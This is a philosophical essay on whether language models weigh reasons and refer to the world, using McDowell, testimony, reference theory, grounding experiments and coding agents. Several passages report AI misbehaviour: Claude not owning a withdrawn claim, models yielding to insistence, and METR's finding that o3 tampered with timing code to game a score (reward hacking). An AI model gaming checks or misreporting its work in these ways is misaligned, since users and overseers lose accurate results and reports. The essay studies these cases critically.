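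Finally, he told Claude to suppose that long-term studies had found that the programs make people more withdrawn and damage their mental health. Claude agreed that this conflicted with what it had said about comfort and would make a ban easier to defend. But it kept writing about what would follow *if* the data showed this, and never said that its earlier claim had been false. This is what Muhammad means when he says that Claude doesn't own its withdrawals.

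Muhammad's last point is less damaging than he thinks. The studies were imaginary, and a careful person should respond by saying what would follow if they were real. Muhammad replies that he objects to caution only because it lets Claude avoid committing itself to anything. To tell caution from evasion, he would have had to show Claude real evidence and see whether its later answers in the same conversation still relied on the comfort. His criticism of the second answer is better, because there Claude accepted the new description without any "if" and changed hardly anything else in its position.

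### How people do on similar tests

People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

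In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised features that only the wrong face had. This is very like Claude's acceptance of "bread", although the psychologists didn't intervene directly in anyone's brain.

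Some of McDowell's critics think that such findings count against his picture of human beings too. *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons* argues that his idea of practical rationality leaves out what psychologists know about how people think. McDowell can answer, as he does about seeing, that an ability that sometimes fails is still an ability. The stocking study is also a rather special case, since the four pairs were identical and people made up a reason for their preference when asked. Most of them would have changed their minds if they had found a hole in the pair they chose.

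Muhammad considers the objection that many people would have hedged as Claude did. He answers that a person's failures are lapses within a practice that can repair them, because others can later remind her of what she said and hold her to it. This is a fair difference, but it concerns what happens after the failure, so it gives us no reason to interpret the same failure as a lapse in a person and as proof of emptiness in a model.

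However, we have other evidence that the shopper can act on reasons. She has raised children, argued with her landlord and given up beliefs she held for years, so a bad explanation of her taste in stockings casts little doubt on that ability. Whether a model has this ability at all is an open question. That is a good reason to give a model's test results more weight, but this applies to successes as well as failures.

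### What would change a fair judge's mind

McDowell could accept all of these results without deciding whether models respond to reasons. His main question in *Experiencing the World* is how thought can be about reality at all, and the tests rest on the assumption that a model's words are about something. Mayne and colleagues assume that when a model writes "chest pain" it is giving a consideration about a man's chest. If its words aren't about anything, an explanation that perfectly predicts its next answer would still not be a reason it had, and a misleading explanation would not be a false report of a reason.

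Someone who sets that worry aside can still learn from experiments. A model would give strong evidence of reflection if it gave up wrong answers when someone explained the mistake and kept right answers when someone merely insisted, however important the speaker claimed to be. Another useful test would be to show GPT-5.2 both of its answers about the car. If it admitted that the principle hadn't decided the matter, and then applied its corrected view to new dilemmas in the same conversation without a reminder, it would have withdrawn a reason and accepted the consequences.

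Finding fault with an accepted reason would be more impressive, but it is hard to test because a model's training text already contains most of the objections. Engineers could avoid this problem by training a model only on books from before 1650. If it argued from those books' descriptions of patients that phlegm doesn't explain coughs, it would have done something that the physicians who wrote the books failed to do.

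Other results would be evidence that models don't act on the reasons they give. Suppose a model's stated reasons changed with the user's mood, its admissions of error made no difference to what it wrote two sentences later, and neither improved as models became more capable in other ways. An occasional failure would make the model like the people with the stockings. If the model failed whenever a reason should have affected what it did, we would have as little ground for saying that it weighed anything as we have for saying so of the woman whose head contained a list of answers.

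## Whether a text-only model can reach the world through what others wrote

When a model writes "chest pain", the researchers who test its reasons assume that it is writing about somebody's chest. A text-only model has never seen a chest or had one. McDowell's account of experience suggests an argument that nothing such a model writes expresses a thought about chests, or about anything else:

1. A thought has content only if the world can count for or against it as a reason, and not merely cause it.
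2. The world can do this only through experience.
3. A text-only model has no experience.
4. Therefore a text-only model has no thoughts with content, and what look like its concepts are empty.

McDowell hasn't made this argument about machines, but the word "empty" comes from Kant's remark that thoughts without content are empty, which McDowell discusses at the start of *Mind and World*.

The first premise rules out simply replying that the world affects a text-only model. It does affect the model, since it rained, somebody wrote that it had rained, and training on the sentence changed the model's parameters. But rain also changes the level of a river, and the river has no thoughts about rain. Someone who believes, with Davidson, that causes can settle what beliefs are about may reject the premise, which is the shortest way out of the argument. But the model's beliefs may then turn out to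 be about text, because Davidson identified a speaker's beliefs by what regularly causes her to say what she says, and what regularly causes a model to write "cup" is other text.

The premise about experience doesn't say whose experience is required, and the woman's husband could correct her about the cup because he had seen it. It is also less obvious than it seems that a text-only model has no experience, because people take in text too. Suppose the woman tells a model that the cup is by the sink, then types in a note from her husband saying that it is on the table. If the note counts against what the model had accepted, the world has corrected the model through two people, and the argument fails.

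### What people learn from others' words

Nobody has checked more than a little of what they know. C. A. J. Coady, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, points out that many of us have never seen a baby born and few of us have examined the circulation of the blood. Our thoughts about birth and circulation are still not empty. This is the best reply to the emptiness argument, and McDowell has a detailed view of how it works for people.

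In "Knowledge by Hearsay" (1993), McDowell considers a tourist who asks a passer-by where the cathedral is and gets an answer. Many philosophers think the tourist knows where it is only if he could argue from the remark to its truth, for instance because passers-by usually know their own city and rarely lie about it. McDowell thinks no such argument is good enough. The tourist can't rule out a practical joke, so the argument shows only that the cathedral is probably there. Similarly, someone watching a roulette wheel on which nearly every slot is red doesn't know that the ball will land on red.

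On McDowell's alternative account, the tourist has heard from someone who knows that the cathedral is on the left. This can be true only if the cathedral is on the left, just as he could see that it was on the left only if it was. The fact itself is now available to him as a reason for turning left, though he doesn't perceive the cathedral, since his knowledge depends on the passer-by in a way that seeing does not.

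To benefit in this way, the tourist has to be responsible in what he believes, so a smirk on the passer-by's face ought to make him hesitate. He also has to understand roughly how people learn things from one another. McDowell rejects the view that a reliable link between remarks and beliefs would be enough even for a hearer who had no idea that another person was speaking his mind. He thinks this view takes knowledge out of the space of reasons. He also denies that we have a general right to presume that speakers are honest and competent. Huang (2008) concludes in *Situating Default Position inside the Space of Reasons* that McDowell only partly belongs among the philosophers who let us trust others by default, because for McDowell this trust is itself a kind of reasoning.

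On McDowell's view, a thinker can know about a cathedral through someone else's words, but only if the thinker can already weigh reasons. The fact that people learn by hearsay doesn't show that a text-only model can weigh reasons, so it doesn't show that the model can learn this way too.

### Whether reading tokens is receiving testimony

Most of a model's training text comes from strangers whom nobody can question, but that alone doesn't prevent the text from conveying knowledge. Christopher Peacocke imagined an archaeologist who finds an isolated relic with a single intelligible sentence on it. He thought she would have no evidence that the sentence was true. McDowell replied that she has some, because she knows what civilisations generally do with inscriptions. So a reader can gain knowledge from writing whose author is long dead, provided the reader can think about what sort of writing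 it is.

Another of Peacocke's examples is more worrying. Mary sometimes looks to see whether it is raining and sometimes relies on astrology. Her friend can't learn from her that it is raining, even on days when she has looked. Training text includes many writers like Mary, such as the physicians who blamed illness on phlegm, and a reader who can't tell when they had looked won't learn much from them. A good model does predict different text after an old medical book than after a modern one, which is at least a start on telling them apart.

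However, it is hard to call pretraining testimony. The tourist can accept what the passer-by tells him or, if he is too cautious, miss the chance to know it. The model has no such choice during pretraining, because the program adjusts its parameters towards every sentence, true or false.

McDowell's "Knowledge by Hearsay" begins by distinguishing what people learn by accepting a particular remark from what a child takes in when she learns her first language, which includes a whole conception of the world. Only the first requires the learner to judge whether a speaker is trustworthy. McDowell quotes Wittgenstein's remark that a child learns facts from people long before she learns that some of them are unreliable. If pretraining resembles either kind of learning, it resembles the child's. In that case, it is no objection that the model didn't assess what it was taking in. But the child later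 becomes able to assess what she took in, so we still have to ask whether a trained model can assess what people tell it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a text-only model can't even treat its input as language. The tokens it receives often aren't words or meaningful parts of words, and a program replaces each with a number. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and they think the network has no way to determine whether its numbers stand for text, proteins or brain scans. They add that the model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

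The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner explain that a model starts with a general-purpose list of numbers for each token and revises it in each layer. An "attention" mechanism mixes in information from the other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. After a few layers, the numbers for "bat" in a sentence about caves differ from those in a sentence about cricket.

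McDowell's distinction between enabling and constitutive questions shows why the comparison with proteins proves less than it appears to. The nerves from the eye and the ear carry much the same kind of impulse, and no single neuron distinguishes light from sound, but the woman can still tell that she is reading a note. Similarly, the question is whether the model as a whole treats a sentence as somebody's report. Suppose a user says that her husband told her the cup was on the table. A model that treats this as his report should take his word less seriously after learning that he has been away all week. Many assistants would write something sensible here, but the earlier evidence that models sometimes give way to mere insistence makes it uncertain how far they are weighing the speaker's word.

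### Borrowed reference

A more modest reply to the emptiness argument concerns words instead of knowledge. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student called Luke who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads an article consisting only of the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and texts that sentence to a friend. His message is false because it is about Peano, and Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has therefore referred to someone about whom he knows next to nothing.

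Mandelkern and Linzen take the explanation from the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, from speaker to speaker, to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can say something false by calling an elm a beech, because the word has a history and he leaves it to experts to say which trees are beeches. Putnam also imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both drew the same conclusions from the word "water", but they were talking about different liquids.

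A text-only model learns its words from the same community as Luke, so perhaps its word "Peano" refers to Peano too. Davidson thought that if lightning striking a swamp created a replica of him by chance, the replica's words would mean nothing because they had no history, but a model's words do have one. Mandelkern and Linzen say that the important question is whether a model belongs to a speech community, and that we shouldn't ask more of models than we ask of children. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

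Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a word's history isn't enough for a model to refer with it. Kripke said that someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but think it could be very slight, since a small child can talk about Napoleon without a theory of names. They leave open whether models have even this slight intention.

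Other philosophers, whom Millière and Buckner survey, try to do without the intention. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because engineers build the model to continue the patterns in its training text, and so to use a name as other people used it. Jessica Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a name. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to libraries, whose books are meaningful because people wrote them. But they notice that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for part of the picture, which is a difficulty for their view because no earlier speaker could have passed this name on. They suggest that if the best explanation of what the model does is that it has intentions, then it has them.

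These replies work well against the claim that a model's sentences are as meaningless as marks left by ants, but less well against the emptiness argument. "Peano" on a photocopy also refers to Peano, and nobody supposes that the photocopier has thoughts about him. Mandelkern and Linzen separate the question of whether a model's *words* refer from whether the *model* does. McDowell's question is harder still, because for him a thinker has to be able to treat something as evidence for or against what she thinks about Peano. Luke can do this, because if a friend sends him Gödel's paper, he can see that he was wrong.

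In Mandelkern and Linzen's last example, which comes closer to McDowell's question, Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with other people is through a screen that displays text and sends messages he composes by thought. He somehow learns to use it, and writes things like "Get me out of here!" as well as the sentence about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy had joined our speech community and was writing about Peano. If they are right, the emptiness argument is wrong to require any experience beyond text.

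But Izzy is a living creature with needs, who sees the screen and wants to get out. McDowell could also doubt that text alone would be enough to teach him to talk, which the example stipulates. The example is still awkward for McDowell, because if Izzy did write sensible replies for years, it would seem very odd to tell him that his thoughts were empty.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reject the idea that a model could acquire a connection with the world through what others wrote. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. On one, a person consults and interprets what people have written, and on the other, she prompts a model and interprets its output. The human side of their diagram also has an arrow from people directly to the world, which represents experience, and the model's side has no such arrow. People connected words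 with snow and Paris by looking, handling things and answering to one another for what they said. A model takes over the results, but Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue that "inheritance is not possession".

Floridi and colleagues define success as follows. Let h be the situation of someone with a question. P_human(h) is the set of claims that she could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set that she would take from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

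P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if it includes nothing that the texts wouldn't have given her. If a model lists soil among the things plants need for photosynthesis, the answer fails. A true claim that no text supports fails as well, and Floridi and colleagues accept this. They mean their definition to pick out unwarranted claims, not only false ones.

The diagram makes their position clear but supports it less than it seems to. Interpretation appears only as something the user does, so the diagram would look the same if the model understood every word. "Inheritance is not possession" is also an odd slogan, since heirs usually do possess what they inherit. The girl who learned that coughs spread inherited that from other people, and she now knows it. Floridi and colleagues would answer that she had senses and a place among speakers before she inherited anything. That is a fair answer, but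 it repeats the premise about experience without giving a separate argument for it.

Models are becoming part of the history on which borrowed reference depends. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite an estimate that at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model. They point out that if a community's practices help to settle what its words mean, as Putnam thought, a technology that takes part in those practices can change those meanings. A new model may learn "beech" partly from what older models wrote. The word could go on referring to beeches as long as some people can still tell them from elms.

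### A world within the model or the one world

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Beatrice Fazi accepts that a text-only model doesn't refer to our world, but denies that its language is therefore fake. A model turns words into lists of numbers and organises their relations into a whole with its own coherence. It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare" without having any memories of summers on the coast. Fazi calls this whole "a representational world within".

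Shane Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, had objected to an earlier version of this view with an argument from Davidson. Suppose someone claims that certain creatures think in concepts entirely unlike ours. If we can translate what they say, the claim is false. If we can't translate any of it, we have no reason to think they are saying anything. We can read a model's English without translating it, and Denson concludes that its sentences are about the one world there is. When a model invents a court case, we count this as a mistake only because we take most of what it writes to be about real courts and cases.

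Fazi replies that the mistake exists only for the people reading. The model continued the text in the most probable way, and on her account an output is true for the model so far as it coheres with the model's own encodings. She compares models to visitors from another planet who could talk to us but would still come from their own world. We would have to reckon with their world, ours and a third that we tried to build together.

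Fazi's view does not easily explain why the model's inner order represents anything. Millière and Buckner give the usual reason for thinking that a representation must be capable of being wrong. A state of a frog's brain may occur when a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent flies-or-bees and could never be wrong, so it wouldn't represent anything in particular. Fazi does allow one kind of failure, a lack of coherence. But McDowell accused Davidson of describing a system of thoughts constrained only by its own coherence, and on McDowell's view such a system wouldn't amount to a world, not even a private one.

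Denson's position is more believable, but it supports a claim about sentences, not about a thinker. He says that we understand a model's sentences without supposing that the model believes them. One of his examples shows what is missing. A philosopher remarks to a friend that the cat is on the mat. The friend takes this for a stock example from a discussion of language, until she points to the door and he sees a cat sitting on a mat. A text-only model can't look at the door. The sentence it writes may be about our world, as Denson says, even if nothing in our world affects whether the model goes on accepting it.

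### What people and models know about things they have never seen

If concepts required the matching experience, people blind from birth would have empty concepts of colour. Philosophers such as John Locke suspected something like this. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with sighted people. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

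Sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words, so blind adults can't simply have been memorising descriptions. Their answers suggested that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For instance, they judged that bats have a mammal's texture and a bird's shape.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) then asked about colour itself in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. So the blind participants lacked some facts about colours but understood well enough why things have the colours they do.

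This is good evidence that a person can have a concept without the sense that normally goes with it, but it leaves open what would happen to someone with no senses at all. All these people could hear and touch, and most had probably stroked a dog. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who raised her hands when someone told her to "look up", while sighted children in blindfolds turned their faces upwards. She had connected "look" with exploring things by touch, whereas a text-only model can connect it only with other words.

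In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several thousand people. The ratings covered general features, such as how pleasant a thing is, and how much people experience it through each sense or by moving a part of the body, such as the foot. Models matched people best on features that have little to do with the body, less well on the senses and worst on movement.

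Text apparently passes on some aspects of human concepts much better than others, but that alone doesn't show that the models lack the concepts. Questions about how much one experiences grass with one's feet are partly about feet, and a person who had never walked might give unusual answers while knowing perfectly well what grass is. The result does count against the claim that models have acquired human concepts *whole*, as the title of Xu and colleagues' paper implies: *Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*.

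Other results are more favourable to text. In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. One of the models, a version of ChatGPT, received only words. The researchers used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects to work out which features the models were using, and found that the models grouped things much as people do. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments across Six Modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked models in the GPT series how similar various colours and musical notes are. They could reconstruct from the answers both the colour wheel and the spiral on which notes an octave apart lie close together. Some of the newer models in that series had also trained on images, but this didn't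 clearly help them with colour.

Floridi and colleagues also discuss a 2025 experiment in which Wu and colleagues kept descriptions of a scene separate from what speakers said in it. When the scene contained something, models learned to give the matching word a higher probability than the frequency of the pairing alone would predict. Disabling certain components in the middle layers weakened the effect. Floridi and colleagues reply that a description of a scene is still a human description, so the models have only learned to match one set of representations with another.

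### Why a matching structure is not openness

That reply is right about what the experiment can show, but it needs an explanation, because matching the world's structure is impressive and surely part of human understanding. A harbour master's tide table helps to show what the match leaves out. The table gives the height of the water at Dover for every hour of next year, usually to within a few centimetres. Its pattern matches the sea's because people calculated it from observations of the sea. But if a storm drives the water over the quay, a sailor who sees this has a reason to stop trusting the table, while the table itself is given no reason to change.

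The colour wheel that researchers reconstructed from GPT's answers arranges red, orange and the other colours correctly. Its correctness doesn't depend on the model having been shown a colour, and a text-only model never has been. McDowell's perceptual openness concerns particular facts, such as that this tomato is red, and how they can correct someone who thinks it is green. A model could know perfectly how colours are related and still have no way of finding out which colour any tomato is. Someone with poor general knowledge but good eyes could at least find out that she was wrong about the tomato.

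Millière and Buckner describe a stricter test than matching. A state inside a model represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses that information, so that altering the state changes the model's behavior in a corresponding way. The state must also have the function of tracking that thing, or we couldn't call it wrong when it fails to. Pretraining seems to give a model's states only the function of tracking words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can give them the function of tracking the world, particularly when people's preferences determine which states survive. People tend to prefer true answers when they can tell which ones are true.

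This is a serious explanation of how a machine's states might come to be about things. It still wouldn't satisfy McDowell, who thinks a state can have the job of tracking something, as the cells in a frog's eye do, without giving anyone a reason. Even if researchers found that a state in a model had the job of tracking tomatoes, we would have to ask whether the model could use a fact about a tomato in making up its mind.

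Unlike the tide table, a text-only model will usually write something different after someone tells it that the water is over the quay, and it may well ask how bad the flooding is. If it does this because it takes the person to have seen the water, then the state of the sea has corrected it through that person's report, even though the model has never been near Dover. If it would write the same thing no matter who told it or how little they could have known, it is only continuing a new string of text.

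## Whether images, tools or a living body would supply what text lacks

An assistant connected to a camera at Dover wouldn't need anyone to tell it that the water was over the quay. Many assistants now accept images and run programs, and engineers use similar models to control robots. The argument that a model's concepts are empty because it has only text doesn't apply to these systems as it stands. But it doesn't follow that they are open to the world in McDowell's sense, since light from the quay also changes a strip of film without giving the film a reason to believe there is a flood.

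### How an image reaches a language model

Engineers often enable a language model to process images by joining it to a second network. Suppose a woman photographs her kitchen and asks an assistant where her cup is.

1. A program shrinks the photograph to, say, 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 576 squares.
2. A network called a vision encoder turns each square into a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the picture.
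3. A small connecting network converts each list into the format that the language model uses for tokens.
4. The language model takes in the 576 lists, followed by the tokens of the question, and predicts an answer as it would for text.

Many image encoders learn from captions. In 2021 OpenAI trained one, CLIP, to match 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. Engineers then train the network that connects the encoder to the language model, and often the language model as well, on pictures with questions and answers.

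Other models learn from text and images together from the start. In Meta's Chameleon (2024), a program replaces each picture with 1,024 tokens from a fixed list of 8,192. A single network then learns to predict the next token in documents that mix text and pictures, whether that token belongs to a word or to a picture.

The two designs can be loosely compared with two philosophical views. In the joined design, the language model learned its concepts from text and the encoder's output is added afterwards, much as experience, for Davidson, causes beliefs without justifying them. In the lecture that Willaschek published, McDowell criticises the American philosopher W. V. Quine for a similar picture. Quine said that our beliefs face "the tribunal of experience", but he thought of experience as the irritation of nerve endings, which can't support or contradict a belief. In Chameleon, the same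 parameters process a picture of a cup and generate text about one, which resembles McDowell's claim that our concepts are already at work in seeing.

The match fails for people, who also have something like a separate encoder, since damage at the back of the brain can destroy a person's sight and leave her speech intact. If a separate component for vision ruled out concepts in seeing, people's seeing wouldn't involve concepts either. A single network doesn't guarantee concepts in seeing, because it could learn the usual order of image fragments and of words without the picture making much difference to what it writes. For McDowell, the wiring belongs to the enabling explanation. To find out whether a picture is a reason for the model, we have to know what the model can do with it.

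### Whether models use the picture or guess

A model can answer many questions about pictures without using the pictures. In 2017 Yash Goyal and colleagues showed that, in a widely used set of such questions, "tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of those that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39 per cent of those that began "How many". Researchers therefore look for pictures in which the usual answer is wrong.

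An Vo and colleagues made such pictures for *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). They added a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, for example, or an extra leg to an animal, and asked leading models to count the stripes or legs. The models counted correctly in ordinary pictures of the same things but averaged only 17 per cent accuracy on the altered ones. Telling them to check their answers, or to go only by details in the image, raised their accuracy by about two percentage points. Removing the background helped much more, so recognising the subject seems to have contributed to the errors.

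People also see what they expect. In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed students playing cards, including trick cards such as a red six of spades. The students needed about 28 thousandths of a second to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. At shorter exposures many of them confidently mistook a trick card for a normal one, but with a longer look most noticed that something was wrong. On these pictures, the models mostly reported what they had learned about Adidas, even though they had the whole picture available throughout, and telling them to look again changed little.

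In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Stephanie Fu and colleagues gave models tasks that depend on the picture and hardly at all on general knowledge, such as judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera. They also read the answers directly from the vision encoder's representations, without a language model. The encoders did far better than the complete models, some of which were close to guessing. The information was still present inside the language model, so such failures can arise because the language model makes little use of the information it has.

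*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) compares this to throwing wooden letters into a pond. Someone could perhaps work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but it doesn't follow that the pond represents the word, because nothing in the pond uses the pattern. McDowell's answer to Evans, that a reason has to be one the thinker can use, applies here too, so the distance of the two points was in the network but wasn't a reason for the model's answer.

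Both studies leave open that these models sometimes use the images they are given. If the woman photographs a receipt and the model correctly reads the total as £14.20, it can't have guessed this from her question. Newer models have also replaced the ones in both studies. But the results show that this ability to use images fails where expectations are strong, which is where a thinker most needs the world to correct her.

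McDowell would still want more than a higher score on such tests. On The Philosophy Forum, Pierre-Normand imagines a monkey that picks fruit by its colour and, in red light, mistakes a white fruit for a ripe apple. A person who notices the red lamp can allow for it, as the tie seller in Sellars's story learned to do. We could photograph a white cup under a red lamp, next to a sheet of ordinary paper, and ask a model what colour the cup is. A model that answered "probably white, because the paper looks red too" would be treating the cup's look as evidence that other facts can undermine. To check that it wasn't repeating a remembered phrase, we would have to vary the case in ways that no writer was likely to have described.

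### A failed test that changes a plan

Engineers call a model an agent when a program runs it in a loop, carrying out each command the model writes and returning the result to it as text. Suppose a library lends books for fourteen days, and a librarian asks an agent why someone who borrowed a book on 20 October 2026 received a reminder a day early. The library's program gives the due date as 2 November instead of 3 November.

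1. The agent guesses that the program counts the day of borrowing as the first of the fourteen days. It plans to add a day to every loan.
2. It makes the change and runs the library's tests. The October date is now right, but a test that used to pass fails. A book borrowed on 1 June should be due on 15 June, and the program now gives 16 June.
3. The agent writes that if the program had been miscounting days, the June date would have been wrong before the change. It wasn't, so the agent abandons the plan and undoes the change.
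4. It looks for a difference between the two loans and notices that the program adds 336 hours to midnight on the day of borrowing. The clocks go back on 25 October, so 336 hours after midnight on 20 October is eleven at night on 2 November.
5. It rewrites the program to count calendar days, and both tests pass.

The case is invented, but coding agents routinely do work of this kind. The June result depended on what the program did when it ran, not on what anybody was likely to write. It reached the agent as the line "expected 15 June, got 16 June", which a human programmer would also read. Unlike a bare sensation, what that line reports can be judged to be true. An agent may therefore be about as close to the facts about files and programs as a programmer is, though it still depends on the librarian for the facts about the reader and her book.

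A failed test doesn't have to work as a reason, though. Some repair programs try one small edit after another until every test passes. They meet the same resistance as the agent and may end up with the same repair, but each failure only eliminates one edit. The agent's case differs at the third step, where it works out what else would have been true if its guess had been right. Even then, the written reasoning may not have led to the change of plan, since models' reasoning sometimes only accompanies what they do. The librarian could find out more by telling the agent that somebody had mistyped the date in the June test. If the test had been the agent's reason for dropping its first plan, the agent ought to reconsider that plan, at least until it noticed the clocks.

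An agent can also make a failure go away by editing the test to expect 16 June. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes did something similar. When METR asked it to make a program faster, it tampered with the code that timed the program. This shows that the result worked as an obstacle to a good score and not as information about the program. The model may still have been able to tell a fast program from one that only appeared fast, just as a student who cheats may be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. A result can correct an agent's belief only if the agent is trying to find out what is the case.

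Coding agents have seen many bugs in their training texts, so unfamiliar surroundings are a better test of whether they can learn from results. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) mention one such test, ARC-AGI-3, in *Transforming Agency*. It consists of small games without instructions, in which players must discover by trial what their moves do and how to win. A model that worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game couldn't be repeating what somebody had written about it, so it must have learned something from the results of its moves. The results might still not have worked as reasons, since a program could also make some progress by remembering which moves had worked.

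Robots receive more than text and grids. In Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), a model receives a camera picture and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and predicts tokens that stand for small movements of a mechanical arm. It then does the same with a new picture. If the hand closes on nothing, the next picture shows the cup still on the table. But a robot vacuum cleaner also turns when it hits a chair leg, and it has no beliefs about chairs. McDowell wants something closer to a robot that concludes that the cup was a reflection, tells the woman who asked for it, and stops relying on its earlier claim that there was a cup on the table. Barandiaran and Almendros think it is too early to judge how well robots of this kind will do.

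### Reason that transforms an animal

Even a robot that did all this would lack something every human learner has, because it wouldn't be alive. McDowell describes second nature as the development of an animal's potential, and says in *Mind and World* that it "could not float free of potentialities that belong to a normal human organism".

Following the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, McDowell distinguishes living in an environment from living in a world. A cat's needs determine what its surroundings are for it, such as a warm place to sleep, a smell of fish or a dog to avoid. A woman has needs too, and a table may be where she eats. But she can also wonder whether the table is oak, or who made it, even when none of her needs depend on the answer. McDowell thinks the cat and the woman are both sensitive to their surroundings, and that her sensitivity has a special form.

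The American philosopher Matthew Boyle defends the general idea behind this. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012), he criticises theories that first explain perception and desire in terms that would apply equally to an animal that can't reflect, and then add reason as a separate ability to monitor and regulate perceptions and desires. On such a theory, seeing the table is the same thing in the woman and the cat, but the woman also has a separate ability to check which of her impressions should become beliefs.

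Boyle finds two problems here, both like difficulties Descartes had with mind and body. The first is how reason could interact with perception in the right way. If reason only accepted or rejected what perception delivered, it would be like an inspector on a production line, who has no part in making what he checks. But the woman's belief about the table is her own view of what she sees. The second problem is how she could be one creature. If perceiving and wanting went on without her reason, she would have to regard the animal that does them as something in her care, as a rider regards a horse, and she would say "it is hungry" instead of "I am hungry". Boyle proposes instead that reason transforms the abilities to perceive and to want.

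*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, argues, on the other side, that animals must perceive in precisely the sense we do, because otherwise they wouldn't perceive at all, and cats plainly see tables. Boyle and McDowell can answer that seeing comes in more than one form. They then have to say what the forms have in common, and their opponents can reasonably ask why an explanation shouldn't begin with what they share.

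Boyle writes about the rational animal and doesn't apply his argument to machines. If he is right about people, human reason is a way of seeing and wanting, so engineers couldn't copy it from our writing as a separate part and join it to a camera and an arm. An assistant with an added vision encoder would be an additive theory in reverse, with the reasoning first and the senses attached later. But his argument doesn't show that only animals could have reason. Aquinas thought that angels have intellects and no sense organs, and his view is compatible with the claim that reason transforms the animals that have it. To rule out a rational machine, McDowell would need a further argument that only something with animal powers could be rational.

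### Aristotle's stone

One possible argument comes from Aristotle, who says in *Nicomachean Ethics* II.1 that we don't have the virtues by nature. A stone naturally moves downwards, and nobody could train it to rise, even by throwing it up ten thousand times. If we had the virtues by nature in that way, no habit could change us. But they aren't contrary to our nature either. Nature makes us able to receive them, and practice completes us.

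Each training step changes a neural network's tendencies, whereas throwing the stone never changes the stone's. A network that used to continue a question with more questions can learn to answer it, and will keep doing so after training ends.

Someone could accept this and say that the network is worse off than the stone, because it has no nature for training to complete. Its parameters are random before pretraining, and the same kind of network can learn English, proteins or the moves of a game. A child, by contrast, wants milk and company, turns towards voices and grabs what is near her, and her upbringing develops these tendencies into table manners and friendships. On this view, training a network is more like carving wood than bringing up a child.

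The comparison with carving works much better for pretraining than for post-training. A few thousand examples can turn a base model into an assistant only because pretraining has given it many abilities, and the same examples would do almost nothing to a random network. So a base model does have something that later training can complete, though it acquired this from other people's second nature instead of from animal life. McDowell's view has no place for a learner that starts with traces of what other people's upbringings produced but without the needs that those upbringings shaped.

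Barandiaran and Almendros give a more exact account of what living things have and models lack. They set out three conditions for being an autonomous agent. An agent must produce and maintain itself by its own activity, as an animal does by eating and healing. It must generate its own norms or goals, and it must be a lasting source of its interaction with its surroundings rather than only respond to them. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, and they call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks".

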